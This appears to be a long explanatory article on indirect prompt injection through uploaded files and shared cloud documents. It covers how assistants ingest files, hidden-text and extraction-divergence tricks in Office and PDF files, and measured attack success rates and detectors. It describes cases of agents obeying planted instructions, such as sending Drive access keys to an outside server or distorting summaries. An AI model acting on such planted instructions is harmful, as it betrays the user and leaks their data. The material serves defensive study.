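# Prompt injection through imported cloud documents and user uploads in LLM agents

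## Prompt injection, and why a file can carry it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM). Someone places instructions in text that the model will process, and the model acts on them as if they came from the person it is working for. The text can be in an ordinary file. Suppose a purchasing manager receives a supplier's contract as a PDF and asks an AI assistant to summarise it. The supplier has added a passage, which the manager does not see, instructing AI assistants to leave the penalty clause out of any summary, or to search the manager's email for rival bids and send them on. What happens next depends on how the model handles the passage and on what the assistant can do.

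An assistant that can only write text can at worst mislead the manager, but many assistants can do more. An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as file search, email or a browser, to carry out a task. To call a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software executes the request and returns the result to the model as more text. The model's context is all the text and images it has when it produces its next output: the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request, earlier messages, tool results and the contents of the contract. In this example, the contract is the carrier, the item that brings the injected instruction into the context.

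In direct prompt injection, the user of an application types the hostile instruction, usually to override the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user or developer puts the instruction in material that the model reads for a task. The manager's case is indirect. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for indirect cases, in which a third party misleads the model much as a phishing email misleads a person. David C's December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system, because the recruiter will give the CV to the LLM.

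Documents in cloud storage can also carry a prompt injection. Schneier (2025), in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, describes an attack on ChatGPT demonstrated by the security researcher Michael Bargury. The attack began with a document shared to the victim's Google Drive. The document looked like a company policy on meetings but contained instructions that a person was unlikely to notice. The victim could also have uploaded the file themselves. When the victim asked for a summary of a recent meeting, ChatGPT instead followed the hidden instructions, searched the Drive for access keys and sent them to an outside server.

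### Origin of the term

The programmer Simon Willison named the attack on 12 September 2022. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had published examples with GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. Goodside asked for a translation from English into French, but the English text contained an instruction to write something else. GPT-3 followed that instruction, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain directions meant to trick it. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointed out that developers were building commercial products the same way, by joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into one string. Three days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work, and people soon got it to reveal its instructions and make threats.

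In these early cases the attacker wrote to the model directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form. It argues that an application that searches the web, reads email or opens documents for a user takes in text by strangers, any of whom can address the model through that text. In the paper's classification, an attacker can leave the text in a web page, code repository or document collection for a system to retrieve, email it to an assistant that processes incoming mail, or trick users into entering it themselves. A file suits all of these routes because it can be stored in a shared folder, sent as an attachment or uploaded by a user.

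Greshake and colleagues tested the idea by building mock assistants on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, with tools for search, email, an address book and a simple memory. Every tool returned prepared content, so nothing touched a real system. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, through a browser sidebar that read whatever page the user had open. Planted instructions steered the models. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known type of filter-evading prompt, but accepted such prompts when they were in a page. In most cases the model then followed the planted instruction for the rest of the conversation. Often the attacker only had to state a goal, and the model worked out how to achieve it.

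Greshake and colleagues made Bing Chat give wrong summaries of search results, an effect that bears directly on the supplier's contract. They warned about the same manipulation where people use models on files to support legal, medical or financial decisions. This manipulation requires no tool call. They demonstrated their attacks but gave no success rates, and their attack on GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, was much less effective inside larger programs. The models of 2023 are long out of date, but the description of the mechanism still applies.

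### One stream for instructions and data

An LLM takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a likely next token. The developer's instructions, the manager's request and the supplier's clauses all enter as tokens in one sequence. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'" for the model, whereas people distinguish an order from the document it applies to.

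Developers try to mark the difference by wrapping each stretch of text in role tags that label it as coming from the system, the user, the model itself or a tool. They also train models to rank the developer's system instructions above the user's, and to treat tool output as information rather than commands. The contents of a file that an agent fetches normally arrive as tool output. But this ranking is a learned tendency, and nothing in the model's construction prevents tokens from the contract from shaping the output as the manager's request does.

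*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much role tags affect the role a model internally assigns to text. The researchers wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of five role tags, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. With the correct tags, the probe assigned the model's reasoning text an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. With all the tags removed, the figure was 83%. With the whole conversation inside user tags, it was 85% again, and the probability of "user" was 2%. The result depended on how the text was written, and the tags made almost no difference. Text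 written like a user's message but placed inside tool tags gave a similar result in several models.

Ye and colleagues call this role confusion. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded in 2% of the runs where the probe measured the least confusion and in 70% of those where it measured the most. This correlation is strong evidence that the missing boundary matters in practice, though it does not rule out other causes.

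A model can follow instructions in a document even when no attacker put them there. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a collected series of posts, describes a chatbot that a developer had connected to the documentation for one of Willison's software projects. When asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot answered as a gerbil. The release notes included a sample prompt that told a model to play one, and the search step had added that passage to the context because it always returns the nearest match, however poor.

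### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting a visitor's entry, such as a username, into a prepared SQL statement. A visitor can then type an entry that ends the statement early and adds a new command, which the database executes. Goodside's translation example closely resembles this attack, because in both cases a developer joins trusted and untrusted text, and the untrusted part takes effect as an instruction.

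SQL injection and prompt injection differ in their remedies. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's entry separately, and the database engine never interprets what is in the slot as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for the same arrangement in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. One GPT-3 model already accepted separate "instruction" and "input" fields, but injections placed in the input field still worked because the fields were separate in the interface and not in the model. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, written four days after the attack was named, Willison (2022) admitted to having no reliable way to beat it. By April 2023 Willison considered parameterised prompts extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

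David C thinks the analogy is harmful because it leads engineers to expect an equivalent fix. Blocking known phrases will not provide one, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. The post instead proposes the "confused deputy" model from computer security, in which a less privileged party gets a more privileged program to use its privileges on that party's behalf. Here, a supplier who may not read the manager's email gains access to it through the manager's assistant, which may. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but the post describes an LLM as "inherently confusable", so its owner has to manage the remaining risk or, if that risk is intolerable, not use an LLM for the job.

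This argument shows why nobody can guarantee that a model will never follow instructions in a contract, but not how often a given model will. Developers can make this less frequent through training, and Willison accepts that they have. The dispute is over how much that reduction helps. Willison considers a system that resists 99% of attacks a failure, because an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds.

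### Jailbreaks, malware and false content

A jailbreak is an attempt to get past a model's safety rules, such as to get advice it would otherwise refuse to give. The attacker is normally the user, whereas in the contract case the user is the victim. Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if it involves joining trusted and untrusted text. The US standards agency NIST put jailbreaking under direct prompt injection, which Willison calls a misclassification in *51 items tagged “promptinjection”*. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two widely used lists of AI security risks, from OWASP and MITRE, also treat jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The categories overlap because many applications keep some of their safety rules in the developer's prompt, where an injected instruction can override them.

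A request in a file to forward a sales spreadsheet breaks no safety rule, so a filter trained on jailbreaks may let it through. The request is harmful only because the wrong person made it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible pretexts. According to OpenAI, spotting such an attack is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

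Malware is code that a computer executes, whereas an injected instruction is ordinary language that takes effect when a model reads it. An agent can encounter either. In August 2026 the researcher Johann Rehberger described an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which the agent downloaded an archive and ran a program that loaded hostile code from it. Rehberger put the attack's success rate at 80%. Willison, in *162 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, first filed this under prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it did not quite belong there because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. A contract that merely misstates a delivery date is a different problem, since it contains false data but no instruction.

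### From source to action

OpenAI analyses prompt injection with a method from older security engineering. An attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Lecture slides from UT Austin place the model's single context between the two. They include stale files, emails and web pages among the possible sources, and note that the influence can be accidental or come from an attacker.

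For the contract, the path begins when the manager uploads the file or the agent fetches it from storage. Software converts the file into text and adds it to the model's context, where it influences the model's output. If that output is a tool call, the surrounding software executes it with whatever permissions the manager has granted, for example by sending an email or changing a record. If the output is only a summary, the manager takes the final action, perhaps by signing the contract.

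Defenders can block this path at any step, but blocking one step does not secure the others. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released in 2026, acts near the end of the path by limiting outbound network requests that could carry private data to an attacker. According to OpenAI's help page, which Willison quotes, an injection in an uploaded file could still affect the behaviour or accuracy of a response. The mode would therefore make the manager's email safer, but it would not make the summary more reliable.

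Researchers usually measure the whole path by an attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the agent did what the injected instruction asked. The rate depends a good deal on how the test defines success. Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarise a web page and counted an attack as successful only if the agent uploaded a file of secrets to a remote server, so a distorted summary did not count. Standard injections succeeded in 26% of runs on gpt-oss-20b and in 0 to 2% on every other model.

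The choice of attacks also affects the measured success rate. One injected email, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, worked on ChatGPT half the time in tests with a single broadly worded user request. The same year, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind re-examined 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaks, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. According to Willison, attacks that could adapt to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. More recent agents do far better in some tests. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test the versions of Claude Code available in July 2026. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with the product's automatic safety checks. The attempts covered 72 indirect injection scenarios that the testers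 had withheld from Anthropic. Willison welcomed the result and asked for more independent confirmation.

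## How uploaded files and cloud documents reach the model

The supplier's contract can enter a model's context by four routes. The manager can upload the file to a chat. An agent can search the manager's cloud storage when a question comes in, using a connector (a link that lets it search or read an outside account). A search service can index the file before anyone asks about it. The manager can also attach the file as source material for a new document. An upload requires the manager to select the file, but a search or an index can bring a file into the context without anyone choosing it.

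### Direct upload

In ChatGPT, the manager clicks a plus sign, selects the contract and types a request. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* lists PDFs, Word documents, presentations, spreadsheets and saved emails among the accepted formats. A document can be up to 512 MB and 2 million tokens. According to Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps*, Gemini users can add up to ten files to a prompt, including files from Google Drive once they have connected it.

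The model may receive only part of an uploaded file. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains that ChatGPT Enterprise extracts a document's text and puts up to 110,000 tokens of it into the context. If a single document is longer, the beginning goes into the context and the rest goes only into a private search index, from which ChatGPT retrieves passages that match the user's question. A clause near the end of a very long contract may therefore reach the model in one conversation but not in another.

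When several documents together exceed the limit, ChatGPT divides the space between them. Suppose the manager uploads a contract of 100,000 tokens and an annex of 40,000. ChatGPT first takes 27,500 tokens from each, then divides the remaining 55,000 tokens of space in proportion to how much of each document is left. The model starts with about 74,000 tokens of the contract and about 36,000 of the annex. OpenAI warns that these details may change without notice. The page still discusses older o-series models, so the figures may be out of date.

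Other file types reach the model differently. ChatGPT usually opens a spreadsheet with Python code, even if the cells contain mostly prose. It interprets pictures in a PDF attached to a prompt but ignores pictures embedded in a Word file. These conversions can also make what the model reads differ from what a person sees.

The system can link an uploaded file to an account, but the account holder may not have written the file. Many documents include an author's name in their properties, and OpenAI says users can ask ChatGPT to find a document's author or creation date. The name is weak evidence of who wrote the document, because anyone with the file can change it.

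### Search at the time of the question

A connector takes more setup than uploading but less work for each file. The manager signs in to Google once and grants ChatGPT access. According to OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT*, in a managed workplace a ChatGPT administrator decides which Drive actions are available, and a Google administrator separately approves the permissions they require. OpenAI's current Drive actions are off by default in Enterprise and Edu workspaces until an administrator enables them, and on by default in Business workspaces, according to its *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*.

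After that, the manager can ask for the latest project plan and its next steps. The model calls a search tool, receives a list of matching files and requests the contents of those it needs. Finding a file and reading it are separate operations, so a file can appear in the results without its text entering the context. The search covers whatever the connected account can open, including files shared with it. Bargury's attack on ChatGPT began with a shared file.

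OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* describes a default setting that lets ChatGPT take low-risk actions without the user's approval, and a stricter one that requires approval before every read or change. Users can also create tasks that start when a new email or Slack message arrives, so a stranger's message can start the agent when nobody has asked it anything.

Claude's connector for Google Drive works similarly. According to Anthropic, Claude can search the Drive, list recent files, read their contents and check who has access to them. It cannot read comments or suggested edits, and may receive only part of a very large file. Anthropic's *Google Drive* lists separate tools for reading a file's contents, metadata and permissions, so the model may be able to find out who owns a file and who can read it, but only by making another call. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*,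 Claude also cites the documents behind an answer, with links where it can. The citation helps the manager find the file, but it does not show who wrote a particular paragraph.

The manager can instead pick a Drive file by name. Claude receives a Google Doc as formatted text without images, a slide deck as plain text, and a spreadsheet with all its tabs. If the file exceeds Google's export limit of about 10 MB, Claude gets only its name and details. Anthropic's software fetches the current version each time the user sends a message, so if someone edits the file during the conversation, the edit also reaches the model.

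Other products choose sources for the user. If a prompt names no file, person or meeting, Microsoft's Copilot Chat tries to choose the best source, which can include the user's work files. In Google Docs, users can select where Gemini may search automatically, according to Google. Google's *Create content, schedule events, and coordinate tasks across Workspace* (2026) describes an extension of this kind of help across the company's office apps, so that a request typed in Gmail or Chat can start work in another app.

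An agent may read documents through an account that does not belong to the user making the request. In Claude Tag, Anthropic's team assistant in public beta, Claude can use its own credential to read Drive in a shared channel. ChatGPT's team tasks, which OpenAI introduced in September 2026, can likewise use a connection that an administrator has set up for the whole team. The agent's access then depends on that connection, regardless of which files the user can open.

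### An index built in advance

A live search queries the storage service for files when a question arrives. An index stores a searchable representation of the files beforehand, so much of the search work is already done. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, uses an index that Microsoft creates automatically for every Copilot customer. Administrators cannot turn it off, but they can exclude particular sites on SharePoint, Microsoft's platform for shared company files.

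Suppose a colleague saves the supplier's contract to a SharePoint site that at least two people can access. Microsoft's software indexes new documents there daily, and updates the index immediately when someone changes an indexed document. It turns the text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. So when the manager asks about late deliveries, Copilot can find the penalty clause even if it uses different words. Copilot then adds the retrieved information to the manager's prompt and sends both to the model.

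This can happen without anyone opening or selecting the contract. Copilot checks that the manager has permission to see each result, which keeps confidential files from people who should not read them, but a hostile contract that the manager is allowed to open will pass the check. Microsoft also ranks content using information about people, including whom the user works with. This helps Copilot find relevant files, but a relevant file can still contain an injected instruction.

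According to Microsoft, if a file is shared through a link that works for everyone in the organisation, its information enters a person's own index only when that person opens the link. The link alone does not put the file into the shared index. Opening the link therefore makes the file available to Copilot, even if the person doesn't intend to use it there.

OpenAI used to offer advance indexing under the name "sync". Users authorised ChatGPT to see and download every file in a Drive, according to OpenAI's *Google Drive app with sync*. The first indexing could take from a few hours to a few days, after which ChatGPT kept up with changes continuously. An administrator could also set up sync for employees without any action on their part. OpenAI retired administrator-managed sync on 16 October 2026, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. Its page on administrator controls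 states that individually authorised sync is no longer available either, although other help pages still describe it. Workplace users now get live access instead. Without sync, ChatGPT makes a one-time request to the connected system, according to OpenAI training material from before the change.

An index can also be out of date. Anthropic's *Using Google Drive cataloging on the Enterprise plan* describes an index of an organisation's Google Docs that might take several hours to reflect a change or deletion. If a company removed a hostile passage from a document, Claude could still retrieve the old text during that time.

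### Source material for a new document

To get a memo about the contract, the manager can type a slash in Word, choose the contract and ask Copilot for a draft. Microsoft's *Draft and add content with Copilot in Word* explains that Copilot may also use other work content, depending on the prompt and the user's permissions. Google (2026) announced in April that its equivalent, "Help me create", writes a first draft from the user's files, emails, chats and the web.

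Even when the user picks the source, someone else can influence which text the model reads. If a user attaches a folder in Word, Copilot draws on the folder's ten most recent files, so anyone who can save to that folder can change the selection. In the Google Docs side panel, Gemini uses only the sources the user adds, but the user can add the files already linked in the document with one click. Whoever inserted those links has then chosen which files are added.

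Drafting also changes the apparent origin of the text, because the memo is the manager's document even if some of its wording came from the supplier. If the manager asks for citations, Copilot can include them, so readers can trace the wording back to the contract. Without citations, an agent that later reads the memo will find a file created by a trusted employee.

### Author, owner, sharer and uploader

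People say "the user's file" in all these cases, but the phrase can refer to four roles. One or more authors wrote the content. The owner controls the stored file, the sharer gave another person access to it, and the uploader put a copy into the system. Three ordinary files show how different people can hold these roles.

| Role | File shared by a stranger | Template downloaded by the user | Colleague's document edited by a contractor |
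|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The stranger, or someone the stranger copied | The template's publisher, then the user | The colleague and the contractor |
| Owner | Usually the stranger | The user, for the saved copy | The colleague |
| Sharer | Usually the stranger | Nobody | The colleague |
| Uploader | Nobody, if the agent fetches it from the cloud | The user | Nobody, if the colleague created it online |

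The storage service shows that the stranger's file has an owner outside the company, which is useful evidence but easy to lose. If the manager downloads the file and uploads it to Copilot Chat, Microsoft saves a copy to OneDrive, its personal cloud storage service. The manager is now the uploader and owner of that copy. The stranger's name may remain in the document's properties or text, but it no longer appears in the record of who controls the file.

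The template would pass a rule that trusts files the user owns and uploads, even though a publisher the user has never met wrote most of it, perhaps including passages the user has not read. By attaching the template, the user shows that they want it read but does not vouch for everything in it.

The user trusts the person in every role for the colleague's document except that of author. The contractor may have added one paragraph yesterday, which a version history could reveal but the owner's name could not. Claude's connector would not read a suggested change until someone accepted it, but if the contractor edited the text directly, Claude would receive the paragraph with the user's next message.

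Some systems record more than one role for a file. In September 2026 OpenAI added shared folders to ChatGPT's file library. A file uploaded to a shared folder belongs to the folder's owner, but the system also records who uploaded it. The owner might never have opened the file, so checking only ownership could attribute it to the wrong person. The uploader may not have written the text either, so a full provenance record would cover who wrote, changed, shared and delivered it.

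### How providers present an upload to the model

A record in the storage system can help the model only if the model receives it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) investigated what assistants receive with an upload because they needed realistic formats for a study of how hostile documents plant false memories. They uploaded the same eight files, including a PDF, a Word document, spreadsheets and code, to the public chat versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. They then asked each assistant, in two separate sessions, to describe and reproduce what it could see.

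| Assistant | Form of the upload | Information with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Text inside labelled tags | File type and position in the list; file name except for PDFs; page numbers for PDFs |
| GPT | Plain text with no visible wrapper | Page markers for PDFs |
| Gemini | A structured record | File name, file type and page markers; excerpts from the front and back of long files |

None of the reported formats has a field for an author, owner, sharer or uploader. A name might appear in the document itself, but the document's writer controls that text. GPT's reported format would separate the contract from the request less clearly than Claude's would.

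The assistants also differed in which files they received directly. Claude needed a tool to open the spreadsheets and the file in XML, a format for structured data. GPT received the XML file as text but needed a tool for the spreadsheets, which fits OpenAI's account of how ChatGPT handles them. Gemini received all eight files directly, with the Excel file converted to a simpler table format.

This evidence comes from the assistants' own descriptions, and a model can misreport or omit parts of its context. The two sessions for each provider agreed, which makes random invention less likely, but both could contain the same error. The Claude sessions used Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, and providers can change these formats at any time.

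In their tests, Pulipaka and colleagues put the document and the user's question together in the user's message, whereas a file fetched through a connector normally arrives as tool output. The same contract might therefore carry a different role tag depending on how it reaches the model, though Ye and colleagues' results suggest that the tag alone offers little protection.

### Instructions in the document and at the end of the prompt

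An attacker who controls only a file must place the instruction among its other contents. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, compared this placement with adding the instruction directly to the prompt. They gave models six kinds of industrial paperwork, including supplier quotations, safety data sheets and customs manifests, and asked for structured reports. They used five synthetic documents for each task and reviewed them by hand to make them realistic.

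The researchers put the hostile instruction either at a random place in the source document or at the end of the prompt. Each instruction aimed to override the task, omit information, falsify it, break the required format or leak data. A program checked each output for text that would indicate success. Over 3,000 trials with five models, instructions in the document succeeded 57.0% of the time and those at the end of the prompt 73.2%. Instructions at the end of the prompt succeeded more often for all five aims, including overriding the task (58%, compared with 37% in the document).

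Watson and colleagues suggest that models may give more weight to text close to where they begin their answer, but they do not establish the cause. The appended instruction was both later in the input and outside the document, so the experiment cannot show whether models gave the document less authority or responded to the instruction's position.

Attack success rates also varied widely between models. Three small open models, with seven or eight billion parameters each, had overall rates between 83.8% and 89.7%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a rate of 55.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had a rate of 10.7%. The small models raise both averages, so 57.0% is a poor estimate of the risk in a current commercial assistant. Even Claude followed 45% of the instructions to falsify information. Watson and colleagues think such an instruction may succeed because it resembles an ordinary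 correction.

The paper is inconsistent about which Claude model it tested, naming Sonnet 4.6 in the description of the experiment and Sonnet 5 in the results. The stated design, with three versions of each instruction, would produce 4,500 trials rather than 3,000. The scoring counts particular strings of text, and in one case Claude flagged a suspicious passage but repeated the confidential reference number in its warning.

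The two conditions also require different access. To add text to the end of the manager's prompt, an attacker would have to tamper with the software that assembles the prompt or persuade the manager to paste the text in. Injections in documents succeed less often but are much easier to deliver, because the supplier only has to send the contract.

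## What a person sees in a file and what the model reads

When the purchasing manager opens the supplier's contract, Word determines what appears on the screen. The model usually receives text that a different program, an extractor, took from the same file. The two programs' output can differ, so the manager can read the whole contract and still not know what the model received. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, calls such a difference an extraction divergence. An attacker can use one to hide an instruction from the manager, or to change the facts the model reports without giving it any instruction.

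### The three choices in extraction

A modern Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a ZIP archive of smaller files. One may contain the body text, while others contain footers, comments, speaker notes or formatting rules. The specification for these formats is more than 5,000 pages long. An extractor reduces the files in the archive to one stream of text, and its developers must make three choices about how it does this.

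The software that extracts text for the model may read only the body of a file, or also its footers, notes and hidden rows. It also determines how stored values are interpreted, including whether to apply the formatting that turns a stored number into the one on the screen. The order of the text depends on the software too, because the slide format's specification sets no reading order for the text boxes on a slide.

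Li uses a budget spreadsheet to show how interpretation can go wrong. One cell stores the total, 1,000,000. The cell's number format makes Excel divide the value by one thousand for display, a common way to present figures in thousands, so the screen shows $1,000. Microsoft's markitdown, a widely used extractor, ignores the format and returns the stored value, so the model receives 1,000,000. In an honest budget, a heading would normally label the amounts as thousands, and the two figures would mean the same thing. Without the heading, a manager could approve a budget of $1,000 while an assistant reports a budget of $1,000,000. The file is valid, and both programs are working as their developers intended.

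The file format determines whether the model also gets a picture of the page. For PDFs, OpenAI's *File inputs* explains that the company's programming interface (API) sends both extracted text and page images to models that can process images. Anthropic's *PDF support* and, for Gemini 3, Google's *Document understanding* describe the same combination. Word and PowerPoint files reach OpenAI's models as text only, and Google warns that Gemini can't interpret the visual appearance of formats other than PDF. For spreadsheets, OpenAI's API takes up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-written summary. The manager can see the rows below that, but they may be missing from the model's context even if nobody has tampered with the file.

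The same product can also treat a PDF differently depending on where it is uploaded. ChatGPT Enterprise interprets the pictures in a PDF attached to a prompt but, according to OpenAI, uses only the text of a PDF stored in a project's files.

### Differences in Office files

Li studied ten widely used open-source extractors. The study analysed source code to find the places from which extractors can read text, such as footers, hidden rows and the alternative text of images. Li calls these places channels. The study then put a unique marker string in each channel in a set of test documents and searched the extractors' output for the markers. For 31 channels, at least one extractor's output differed from what Office shows by default. In 19 of these, the output included content that a person would not see, and in the other 12 it omitted content that a person would see.

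The problem varies by file format. PowerPoint accounts for ten of the 19 channels that exposed unseen content but only one of the 12 that dropped visible content. Word accounts for four that exposed unseen content and eight that dropped visible content. Two Word extractors left out six kinds of visible text, including footers, footnotes and text boxes. Excel accounts for five channels that exposed unseen content and three that dropped visible content.

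Extraction can still change text that both the person and the model receive. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned 1,000,000 in the budget example. Four of the five PowerPoint extractors returned the text boxes on a test slide in a different order than a person would read them.

Li describes this as the first systematic study of the problem in Office files, but three months earlier *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) had examined how such files reach language models. It found that an extractor's version, output mode and settings can all change what the model receives, and concluded that choosing an extractor is a security decision. A routine software library update could therefore change what a company's assistant reads without anyone reviewing the change.

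### Tests on deployed assistants

Li then designed five attacks without instructions. In one, a compliance report falsely claimed a security certification in text that Word did not display. In another, a pump manual gave the pump's maximum safe pressure, 80 psi, in a visible footer that some extractors drop. The other three changed an amount of money, reversed which party to a contract indemnifies the other, and turned "authorized" into "unauthorized". In each case the page looked normal to a person.

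Li tested four chat assistants and four coding agents, as deployed in October 2026, and ran each attack ten times against each system. Li counted an attack as successful if the response adopted the attacker's version without mentioning a discrepancy. The table gives the number of successes out of ten.

| System | False hidden claim | Missing limit | Changed amount | Reversed roles | Reversed word | Attack success rate |
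|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Copilot CLI (coding agent) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 86% |
| Codex (coding agent) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 10 | 82% |
| Claude | 10 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 9 | 80% |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80% |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40% |
| Claude Code (coding agent) | 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 24% |
| Antigravity (coding agent) | 0 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 22% |

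The attacks succeeded in 64% of the 400 trials, but the rate varied widely, even between products from the same company. They succeeded in every trial against Google's Gemini and 22% of trials against its coding agent Antigravity, and in 80% against Anthropic's Claude and 24% against Claude Code. The agents' recorded tool calls help explain these differences. Copilot CLI and Codex relied on text from standard extraction, whereas Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the file and inspected its parts. In one case, Antigravity reported that a cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000.

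To separate the effect of extraction from that of the model, Li gave extracted text directly to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, with a neutral question about it. This experiment left out the reversed contract roles. Every model gave the attacker's answer in all ten trials of each attack when the text came from the hostile files, and every answer was correct when it came from clean versions. Better reasoning could not recover information missing from the context. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual items, but the extractor had ignored their formatting too, so the sum matched.

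Results from Notion, a document application that lets users choose between models, fit this explanation. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered from the extracted text alone, and all five attacks succeeded against them every time. Grok 4.6 also used an image model to examine the rendered page, and none of the attacks succeeded against it.

The 64% figure is an average over five attacks that Li chose, with only a few documents for each, so it doesn't measure how often Office files mislead assistants in ordinary use. The comparison between chat assistants and coding agents is also imperfect, because the assistants received only a general request for a summary while the agents received a task suited to each document. A manager who checked the answer against the page could notice the difference. Li considers the risk greatest when one person inspects the file and another acts on the model's output.

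### Two views of one PDF

PDFs have a similar weakness for a different reason. The commands that draw characters on a page are partly separate from the information that lets software extract the text. This separation can make a document searchable or accessible to blind readers, but it also means that the extracted text can differ from what the page shows. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) calls a file that exploits this difference a split-view PDF.

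The researchers searched for such mismatches systematically. They generated 532 groups of test files from a machine-readable description of the PDF format and ran them through several PDF programs. In 72 groups, the programs extracted different text from the same file. The researchers merged groups with a common cause, checked that the page still looked normal, and were left with 25 distinct mechanisms. Eleven of these leave extractable text in the file that the page doesn't show. Three substitute different text for the visible words, three change the reading order, and eight make extractors misidentify the characters. A filter that looks for hidden passages is of little use against these other 14 mechanisms.

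Liu and Ming tested the 25 mechanisms on 16 PDF-processing programs, and each mechanism worked on at least one program. The text that Adobe Acrobat extracted differed from the page it displayed for nine of the mechanisms. For PDFium, an open-source engine, the two differed for 22.

They then sent PDFs containing false claims or answers, rather than instructions, to seven commercial AI services through their official APIs. Of the 25 mechanisms, the number that affected a service's answers ranged from 12 (Gemini 3) to 21 (GPT-5.4). A mechanism counted if it worked at least once in ten calls, so these figures are not attack success rates. Still, 161 of the 169 successful combinations of mechanism, service and type of task worked in at least eight calls out of ten. When the researchers removed the mechanisms but kept the visible text and the prompts, none of 1,260 runs produced the false content.

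The route to the model again made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was exposed to 15 mechanisms through the API and 19 through Anthropic's web chat. GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 through OpenAI's API and 17 through Microsoft's cloud service. Three Claude models of different sizes were exposed to the same 15 through the same API. Two popular applications for running models on one's own computer also passed on false content, from 16 and 17 of the mechanisms.

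If the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs processed these PDFs as their documentation describes, the models received an image of each page along with the false text, and still repeated the text. Giving a model both evidently does not ensure that it will compare them.

### Hidden instructions and altered facts

A hidden instruction makes the model depart from the manager's request, but a model that reads an altered fact still does exactly what the manager asked. It may accurately report a penalty clause that is in the text it read but isn't visible in the manager's copy.

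Hidden commands and misleading content require different defences. Software that screens text for injected instructions may detect a hidden command, but it would miss the number 1,000,000, an ordinary sentence about a certification, or a pressure limit that has been left out. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents would not stop these attacks either, because they don't depend on the model obeying anything.

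Hidden instructions are harder to detect after extraction, because plain text no longer shows that a passage was invisible on the page. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) built a collection of 29,322 PDFs to measure how much this matters. They generated 4,983 harmless one-page documents, including memos, invoices and course handouts, then made variants of them. The collection has 9,774 files with a hidden instruction and 19,548 without. Some of the harmless files are variants paired with injected ones, so that a detector could not do well merely by noticing that software had modified a file.

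PromptGuard, Meta's classifier for detecting injections in text, found only 25% of the injected files when given extracted text. The researchers' detector combined the text with features of the PDF's structure, such as character position and size. On 2,919 files withheld from training, it missed two of the 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.960.

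A false-alarm rate of 4% is still high for everyday use. If one file in a thousand were hostile, the detector would raise about 40 false alarms for each real attack. Its performance also depended on having seen similar attacks. In a separate test, whole families of hiding methods were left out of training. For one family, the detector scored the injected file above its harmless partner in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

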